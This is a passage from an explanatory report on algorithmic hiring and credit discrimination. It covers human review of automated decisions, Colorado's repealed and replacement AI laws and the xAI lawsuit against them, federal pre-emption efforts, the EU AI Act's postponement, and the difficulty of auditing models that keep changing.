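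A ratio of 1 means that women and men reached a list at the same rate:

| How candidates were chosen | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The algorithm's top suggestions, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the suggestions and then searched | 0.85 |
| – their picks from the algorithm's list | 0.79 |
| – their picks from their own later searches | 0.88 |

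The safest comparison is within the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters used the list. In those vacancies, the ratio was 0.71 among the algorithm's top suggestions and 0.85 among the people recruiters contacted. Both figures come from the same vacancies, so differences between jobs cannot explain the improvement.

The further claim, that recruiters do better with the algorithm than without it, is less secure. Recruiters chose which vacancies to use it for, often based on the industry or how hard the job was to fill. The algorithm's own suggestions were also slightly more equal for those vacancies than for vacancies overall, which suggests that the jobs differed. The paper also gives the improvement as 0.063 in one place, but its averages imply 0.041.

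The study covers sex but not ethnicity, age or disability. It counts who was contacted, because Jobindex does not learn who was hired. Kaya works for Jobindex. The ratios compare women and men across the whole database, so a value below 1 may partly reflect which occupations had vacancies.

Working conditions probably explain much of the contrast with the American experiment. The Danish recruiters were professionals who viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy on average. They could add candidates the algorithm had missed, and their own searches produced the most equal results. Participants in the American experiment had only five people to choose from, with race visible and a time limit. Attention also matters. Kaya and Bogers found that the lists became more equal at each step from viewing a CV to opening it to contacting the candidate. They also cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which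 experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI, apparently because a better one made them less alert.

Neither study tested appeals, in which people challenge a decision that went against them and can supply new facts. Those facts may make appeals work better than routine review, but only for people who appeal.

### Why one explanation rarely reveals discrimination

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the software rejects everyone who has spent more than a year out of work. That excludes 100 men and 300 women, many of whom had been raising children. The selection rate is 90% for men and 70% for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.78.

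All 400 rejected applicants get the same letter, which says that they would have passed without the gap in employment. The letter is true and easy to understand, and probably meets the standard in the Austrian case. It gives no sign of discrimination, because adverse impact is a difference between groups and each applicant sees only their own result. An applicant who asked whether a man with the same record would have passed would be told, truthfully, that he would not.

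Human review has the same limitation. A reviewer who opens one woman's file will find a real employment gap and a correctly applied rule. If 5% of the rejected applicants appeal and all of them win, that adds 15 women and five men, and the ratio rises from 0.78 to 0.79.

Correcting the data would not help either, because the dates of employment are already correct. The health-care algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs had the same kind of fault. A patient could have checked every insurance claim on file without discovering that the algorithm predicted the wrong thing.

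Explanations expose discrimination when the protected trait is an input. Xenidis describes a case in Finland in which a finance company refused a man online credit, using a score based partly on sex, language, age and place of residence. Finland's equality tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds. Most developers now leave such traits out, so a truthful explanation will seldom reveal discrimination this clearly.

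### What individual rights do well

The best argument for these rights is that errors in personal data are common, and the person concerned is often the only one who can spot them. In a US Federal Trade Commission study published in 2013, about 1,000 people checked their credit reports. One in five found an error that a credit-reporting company then corrected, and about one in 20 had errors serious enough to risk worse terms on a loan. A bias audit would not have found those errors, because bias audits don't check whether the records are accurate.

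Individual review can also protect people whose disadvantage doesn't show up in statistics, such as an applicant with a hand tremor who has to play a timed game. The applicant needs to know about the game beforehand and be able to ask for a different test.

There is also a moral argument that someone who loses a benefit or a job opportunity should be able to learn why and respond, even if the response doesn't change the decision, because otherwise the organisation treats them as a score to process.

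Notices also prompt the complaints that many regulators depend on, and explanations can provide further clues. If a trade union collected the 400 letters in the example, it would see that three-quarters had gone to women. It would still need to know how many women and men had applied, but it would have good reason to ask. A European court might treat a refusal to answer as one sign of discrimination.

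Reviewing rejections on request would take employers little time. For the average position in the pymetrics data, the software rejected about 1,000 applicants. If 5% of them asked for a review and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take about 12 hours. An audit, by contrast, needs data on protected traits and someone who can analyse them. But the law leaves it to applicants to ask for a review, and people with time, confidence and a good command of the language are more likely to ask. If men appeal more often than women, the reviews could widen the gap between them.

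### What makes a review real

Courts have had to distinguish real human review from token review. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said staff had examined the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the dismissals as automated decisions.

Reviewers need enough time to form an independent view, and four minutes for five résumés is evidently too little. They also need the authority to overturn the software's advice without giving more justification than they would for accepting it. If reviewers must write a page to reject the advice but can accept it with one click, most will accept it.

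Information matters just as much. Reviewers should see the original application, the factors that lowered the score, anything the applicant has added and the tool's known weaknesses. They should also see the tool's results by group, which an individual file can't show. The Danish evidence suggests that reviewers should also be able to look beyond what the software has selected.

Finally, the organisation should record how often reviewers change decisions, for which groups and why. A low rate is hard to interpret, because the software may be right or staff may be approving its decisions without checking them. An employer can test which by giving some reviewers the files without the scores. If they disagree with the software in 20% of cases, while colleagues who see the scores change only 2%, the scores are swaying the reviewers. Human review is then adding very little, though the comparison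 doesn't show whether the reviewers or the software are right. Neither Article 22 nor California's rules expressly require an employer to publish such figures.

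## Why are rules delayed or withdrawn while deployment continues?

Some of the strictest duties meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination are not in force. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring companies to look for discrimination and guard against it, but postponed it and then repealed it before it took effect. The EU postponed its duties for hiring, credit and welfare systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Organisations kept using the software in the meantime, under older laws that give little guidance on how to test it.

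### Colorado's two laws

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. The law covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important services. Vendors and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial change.

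The law was due to take effect in February 2026. Polis had signed it despite "reservations", and attempts to amend it in 2025 failed, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), an update from EPIC, a privacy group that supports state AI laws. At a special session in August 2025, legislators agreed only to postpone the start to June 2026, the news site StateScoop reports.

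Events then moved quickly in the spring of 2026:

- **17 March:** A state working group proposed replacing most of the duties with notices and disclosures.
- **9 April:** xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law.
- **24 April:** The US Justice Department moved to intervene on xAI's side. The same day, both of them and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, asked the court to suspend the deadlines in the case.
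- **27 April:** A magistrate judge shielded alleged violations from penalties until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).
- **1 May:** Legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189.
- **14 May:** Polis signed it. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

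The working group had published its plan three weeks before the lawsuit, so the suit did not start the retreat. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, a law firm briefing, notes that the bill somewhat resembles that plan. The suit probably added pressure, as did the schedule, since the legislative session ended in mid-May and the old law would have taken effect on 30 June.

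The table compares the two laws using the signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* and another law firm's analysis, Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Vendors and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk-management programme | Deployers | Dropped |
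| Yearly impact assessment | Deployers | Dropped |
| Report of discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Vendors and deployers | Dropped |
| Vendor's information for deployers | Included testing and data governance | Remains, but covers mainly uses, data categories, known limits and instructions |
| Notice to the people affected | Yes | Remains, with less detail |
| Correction and human review after a bad outcome | Yes | Remains, with review only where "commercially reasonable" |
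| Liability under existing discrimination law | Yes | Remains; courts divide fault between vendor and deployer |
| Enforcement of the law's own duties | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The 2024 law would have required lenders to look for discrimination before anybody complained. The 2026 law instead requires them to tell a rejected borrower that software influenced the decision and explain how to ask for a review. One person's file seldom shows a gap between groups, so the new duties will expose less discrimination than the old ones could have.

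The replacement is stronger in some respects, though. It drops exemptions for banks and covers software that is more than a trivial factor in a decision, which is probably a lower threshold than "substantial factor". It also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Goodwin expects vendors and deployers to keep testing their systems so they can show they were careful. That is plausible for companies that expect lawsuits, but the law gives applicants no new right to sue, and most applicants will never have the evidence for a claim under the older statutes.

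The legislature also gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for enforcement in the first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. New York's audit law came with no new money, and its enforcement was weak.

Much now depends on the attorney general's rules, which are due by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. An October draft presumes that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the decision matched it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this confuses correlation with causation. A careful reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the software, and the presumption would then apply to an employer because its software was accurate.

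The objection is fair, but a company can rebut the draft's presumption by showing that someone independently reviewed substantial information. Without a presumption, employers could decide that the law doesn't cover them, as many seem to have done in New York. Experiments in which people copied a biased AI's recommendations also suggest that when a person agrees with an AI, the AI has often influenced them.

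### The constitutional arguments

No court has decided whether the 2024 law was constitutional. xAI's complaint makes claims about speech, vagueness, interstate commerce and equal protection.

xAI argues that building an AI model is an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. On this view, a duty to prevent discriminatory outputs forces the company to change its own expression, much as a state might force a newspaper to change an editorial. The complaint objects to making developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026).

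The most helpful precedent for xAI is probably *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to make wedding websites for same-sex couples. Colorado's best answer is that rejecting a job applicant is conduct, even if a computer puts the rejection into words. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a regulation of speech. The 2024 law applied to models used in important decisions, not to opinions a chatbot gives in ordinary conversation. The speech argument is therefore much weaker for a credit score than for Grok's answers about politics.

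A law is unconstitutionally vague if people cannot tell what it forbids. Courts have applied "reasonable care" to drivers and doctors for generations, and they tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses than in criminal law. The 2024 law also let companies demonstrate care by following a published federal risk framework. But while drivers know roughly what careful driving is, a vendor could be sincerely unsure which standard of fairness the state meant, because the COMPAS dispute showed that a tool can satisfy one reasonable standard and fail another.

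**Interstate commerce.** xAI also says that Colorado was regulating companies in other states. Colorado can reply that its law covered only companies doing business in Colorado, and that the Supreme Court interpreted this kind of objection narrowly in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

In challenging the Colorado AI Act, the Justice Department (2026) relied only on an equal protection claim. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) divides the claim into two arguments. The department says that the law compelled discrimination, because a company worried about unequal effects would adjust its model by race or sex. It also says that the law authorised discrimination by exempting systems whose only purpose was to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

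A company can often close a gap without treating people differently because of their group, though the first argument depends on this being impossible. It can drop an input that predicts little, or choose a better target. Changing the health-care algorithm's target narrowed the gap without using race. It also made the scores a better guide to who was sick, which is hard to reconcile with the department's claim that such laws "force AI models to produce false results". But a company that set a lower pass mark for one race would be doing what the department describes.

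According to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law*, the department also objected that statistical disparities alone could make a company liable. But the law's definition covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, so Colorado could argue that a disparity with a lawful justification was not covered. If the department's argument succeeded in full, it would also threaten disparate-impact claims under the federal employment and housing statutes.

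Colorado would have had more trouble defending the exemption for diversity. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions and required a very strong justification for classifying people by race. The state could have answered that exempting a system from one statute doesn't make it lawful under others. A court could also have struck down the exemption and kept the rest of the statute.

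The 2026 law contains neither the duty of care nor the exemption, so EPIC thinks some or all of the claims may now be moot. But the case may not be over. Under the April order, xAI can file its request for an injunction within 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules for the 2024 law or any replacement.

Accounts differ on who benefits from the pause. Cooper and colleagues describe a promise not to enforce the law against xAI, while Bloomberg Government describes a general pause in enforcement. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement was still suspended in October. A new challenge would have fewer grounds, since courts usually give states more room to require factual notices than to regulate opinions. xAI sued over a California law on disclosing training data. The trial court refused to block that law while the case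 continued, and xAI appealed.

### The federal campaign against state laws

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, but Congress has to provide the authority, so a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had supported the ban, while the state's attorney general was among 40 attorneys general who opposed it.

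In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws. It also told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, but the department had not done so by late April, according to Cooper and colleagues. The order singled out Colorado's AI law for criticism, and the federal government later intervened in a case seeking to invalidate it. This appears to be the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

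In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill in June that would block some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the blocked laws as those "related to AI development". Under that wording, a state might lose the power to tell a vendor how to train a hiring model but keep the power to regulate how employers use one. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the bill would block a rule that requires the vendor to test for bias.

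The Federal Trade Commission went further on 1 July. It said in a proposed policy statement that companies may break consumer law if they train chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*). Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the warning also covers companies that "alter or steer" outputs to comply with laws such as Colorado's.

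The theory is that customers expect accurate output, so secretly adjusting it deceives them. A vendor could avoid most of the legal risk by telling customers what it had changed and why. A policy statement also doesn't bind courts or override state law. It could still frighten a vendor into leaving a biased model uncorrected, since a federal investigation is expensive even for a company that would win. Writing for a digital-rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

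Supporters of pre-emption reasonably argue that a vendor selling one product in 50 states may face 50 definitions of a covered decision. California's and Colorado's definitions already differ, and both Polis and Weiser have complained about a "state-by-state patchwork". The usual remedy is a national standard that replaces the state rules. A three-year ban without equivalent federal duties would instead leave a gap in regulation, at a time when federal agencies have stopped enforcing disparate-impact law.

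State AI laws still stood in late November 2026 but remained in dispute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC had contested every federal attempt to pre-empt them since December 2025. Smith (2026), writing in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* after Democratic gains in the midterm elections, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive for now but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

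### Why the European Union postponed its rules

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk AI systems. Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, and the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744 in July, weeks before the original deadline. The regulation moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It set an August 2028 deadline for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices.

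The main official reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The AI Act states its duties in general terms. For example, a vendor must examine its data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, but the Act does not specify which groups to compare, which measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in these details. A vendor that follows an approved standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators must assume it has met the corresponding duty unless they can show otherwise.

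In 2023, the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline and later aimed for the end of 2026. The standard most relevant to discrimination is prEN 18283, on concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. It is still a draft, so following it cannot yet give anyone a presumption of conformity.

Vendors reasonably complained that a company building its testing around its own reading of the Act might have to redo the work a few months later, when the standard appeared. Large companies can afford to do the work twice, but a start-up may not be able to.

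However, standards are optional, and the Act would have worked without them. Companies already comply with the GDPR and discrimination law by interpreting their general wording, and regulators could have been lenient about honest mistakes. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards are late. A bias standard can require a vendor to calculate selection rates by sex and age, but only a court can decide the hardest question, which is whether the resulting gap is justified.

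Some systems will be exempt for longer than the 16-month postponement. The Act exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly, and this exemption now covers most high-risk systems launched before the new start date. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 may therefore never have to meet the requirements for it. However, systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them. The exemption also gives vendors a reason not to redesign an old model, even when a redesign might make it fairer.

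Europeans still have some protection during the delay because the GDPR and the equality directives apply. The Dutch and French equality bodies used discrimination law against Meta without needing the AI Act.

### Testing software that keeps changing

New York's law lets an employer rely on one audit for a whole year. If a vendor replaces its model every month and the auditor examines only one version, that version makes about a twelfth of the year's decisions.

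More frequent audits run into a shortage of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between selection rates s₁ and s₂ at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs roughly this many applicants from each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

If the selection rates are 50% and 40%, an impact ratio of 0.8, detecting the difference requires about 384 applicants from each group. An employer that receives 100 applications a month from each group would need almost four months of results, and the vendor would have replaced the model three times by then. Pooling results across employers would provide enough data sooner but could hide a gap at one of them.

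A vendor can avoid part of this problem by running every new version on the same stored set of test applications before release. This takes hours and shows whether an update has widened a gap between groups, but not how real applicants will fare. pymetrics tested every model in roughly this way, and its models still produced adverse impact in dozens of positions.

Colorado's 2026 law requires vendors to notify deployers of any update likely to affect the system's results in a way that matters for its intended use, and to keep version identifiers and change logs for three years. A rejected applicant can ask for the name and version number of the software. That information would help in a case like the one against Workday, where the parties dispute which applicants the software scored. But unlike the repealed law, the new one doesn't require anyone to reassess a system after a major change.

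A version number is less informative when a tool uses a language model. An older scoring tool takes fixed inputs, produces a number and compares it with a threshold, so an auditor can test all three. A language model's output also depends on the prompt, which an employer may rewrite in a minute, and on the underlying model, which another company may update. In one set of experiments, adding a description of the company's culture to the prompt changed the results.

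A more basic difficulty is that an auditor may be unable to calculate a selection rate for an AI agent, which carries out a series of steps on its own. For example, an agent might search a database, write to 50 promising people and stop when ten have replied. It would have rejected nobody, and there might be no list of the people it passed over. Without that list, the auditor doesn't know who was in the pool. The unrecorded searches in Barcelona caused the same problem.

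Legal definitions can miss newer uses as well. Colorado's law leaves out tools that a person uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. An employer could ask a language model to summarise 200 résumés without scoring them. If the summaries described men as leading projects and women as helping with them, they could influence every later decision, but the employer would argue that the law didn't cover the tool because it only summarised.

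David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology early on but cannot yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Delaying rules may be reasonable for language-model agents, which are nearer the early stage, but the argument for delay may be weak for hiring software, which has already reached the later one.

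### How many employers already use the tools?

More than 90% of US employers use algorithms in hiring, according to a widely repeated claim. But *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) cites Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. Both figures could be right, because they count different things.

The 90% figure probably comes from *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and Accenture. It surveyed more than 2,000 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, and over 90% said their companies used recruiting software to filter or rank candidates. This includes software that applies simple rules, such as rejecting anyone without a degree, which few people would call AI. Companies that buy recruiting software also tend to be larger than average.

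The Census survey asks businesses whether they have recently used AI in any part of their work. Most businesses are small, and each counts once, so a restaurant with eight staff that has never bought hiring software counts as much as a retailer that screens a million job applicants. The survey would also record a business as an AI user if it used AI only to write advertisements, and might miss one whose manager doesn't think of a résumé filter as AI.

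Neither figure measures the share of applicants screened by software, which matters more for discrimination. Suppose 25 of 100 businesses use hiring software and receive 2,000 applications each, while the other 75 receive 20 each. The software then screens 50,000 of the 51,500 applications, or 97%. Legislators who take the Census figure to mean they have plenty of time may be mistaken.

### What waiting saves and what it costs

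Delay is easiest to justify for small firms, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose a thorough bias test costs $50,000. That is $100 per applicant for an employer with 500 applicants, but about one cent per application for a vendor the size of pymetrics, which handled 4.2 million. Rules that put the cost on small deployers could push them back to methods that nobody tests, or leave the market to the biggest vendors.

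Small firms did not obviously gain from Colorado's change of law. The 2024 law excused many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme and the impact assessments. The 2026 law has lighter duties but no exemption for small organisations (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Putting the main testing duty on vendors would address the fixed cost of compliance more directly, although an employer would still have to check its own threshold and results.

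There is little evidence of what compliance costs. Crenshaw complains, with good reason, that Colorado published no quantitative estimate, and asks for at least 12 months after the final rules. But the Chamber's comments contain no estimate either. In 2021 the European Commission predicted that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking conformity. A supporting study estimated that building a quality-management system from nothing would cost €193,000 to €330,000. Most vendors could afford the Commission's figures, but the cost of a new quality-management system could put a small vendor out of business. All of these figures were forecasts made before the final text existed, and because of the delay, nobody has yet measured the real cost.

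A second reason to delay a rule is that it could discourage the use of software and so preserve discrimination by people, as Amsterdam's experience showed. This argument is weaker against requiring tests than against banning software, because an employer would use tests to find out whether its software treats people better than its recruiters do.

Disagreement over how to measure discrimination is also a reason for caution. If a law makes one number the target, companies will optimise for it, and a badly chosen target can stay in law for decades. But legislators can require companies to report several measures without setting a pass mark for any of them. US employers have worked under a rough measure, the four-fifths rule, since 1978.

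The harm during a delay is hard to measure, but one estimate illustrates its possible scale. The pymetrics researchers estimated that Black applicants missed 11,513 recommendations over about four years in the positions with adverse impact, or about 240 a month. At that rate, they would miss about 3,800 recommendations from a single vendor during the EU's 16-month postponement. This figure is not a forecast for Europe, because the positions were in many countries and the models may have changed since.

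A rule also prevents only some wrongful rejections. Each month of delay saves the rule's monthly cost but allows the rejections it would have prevented. People who argue about speed mostly discuss the rule's cost and the total number of wrongful rejections, but the share that the rule would prevent may matter more. Local Law 144 permits any audit result and probably prevents little, so postponing it would have done little damage. The UK data regulator's audits led vendors to accept almost 300 recommendations, and delaying something similar would harm applicants more.

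Entrenched systems are better evidence against delaying rules. France's benefits agency used its disputed 2018 scoring model until January 2026, through years of publicity and more than a year of litigation. Systems become entrenched as staff learn to use them, contracts renew, and later models train on decisions that earlier ones shaped. But Meta changed how it delivered US housing adverts after a settlement, so even a very large system can change when a court can enforce the agreement.

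Repairing harm can cost far more than preventing it. Compensating 20,000 parents wronged in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal costs €600 million, even at the minimum rate. But the example overstates the case for early rules, because a harsh benefits law caused much of the harm and existing law already forbade the use of nationality. Enforcing that ban sooner would have helped more than passing another law.

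Colorado and the EU could have postponed the expensive duties and kept the cheap ones that preserve evidence. An auditor can test 2026 decisions in 2028 only if someone kept the inputs, scores, thresholds and version numbers, because nobody can recreate those records later. In the letter, Crenshaw also suggests staged dates as a fallback, but would start with human review. The EU postponed the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems together with the rest, so the Act won't require those logs until December 2027.
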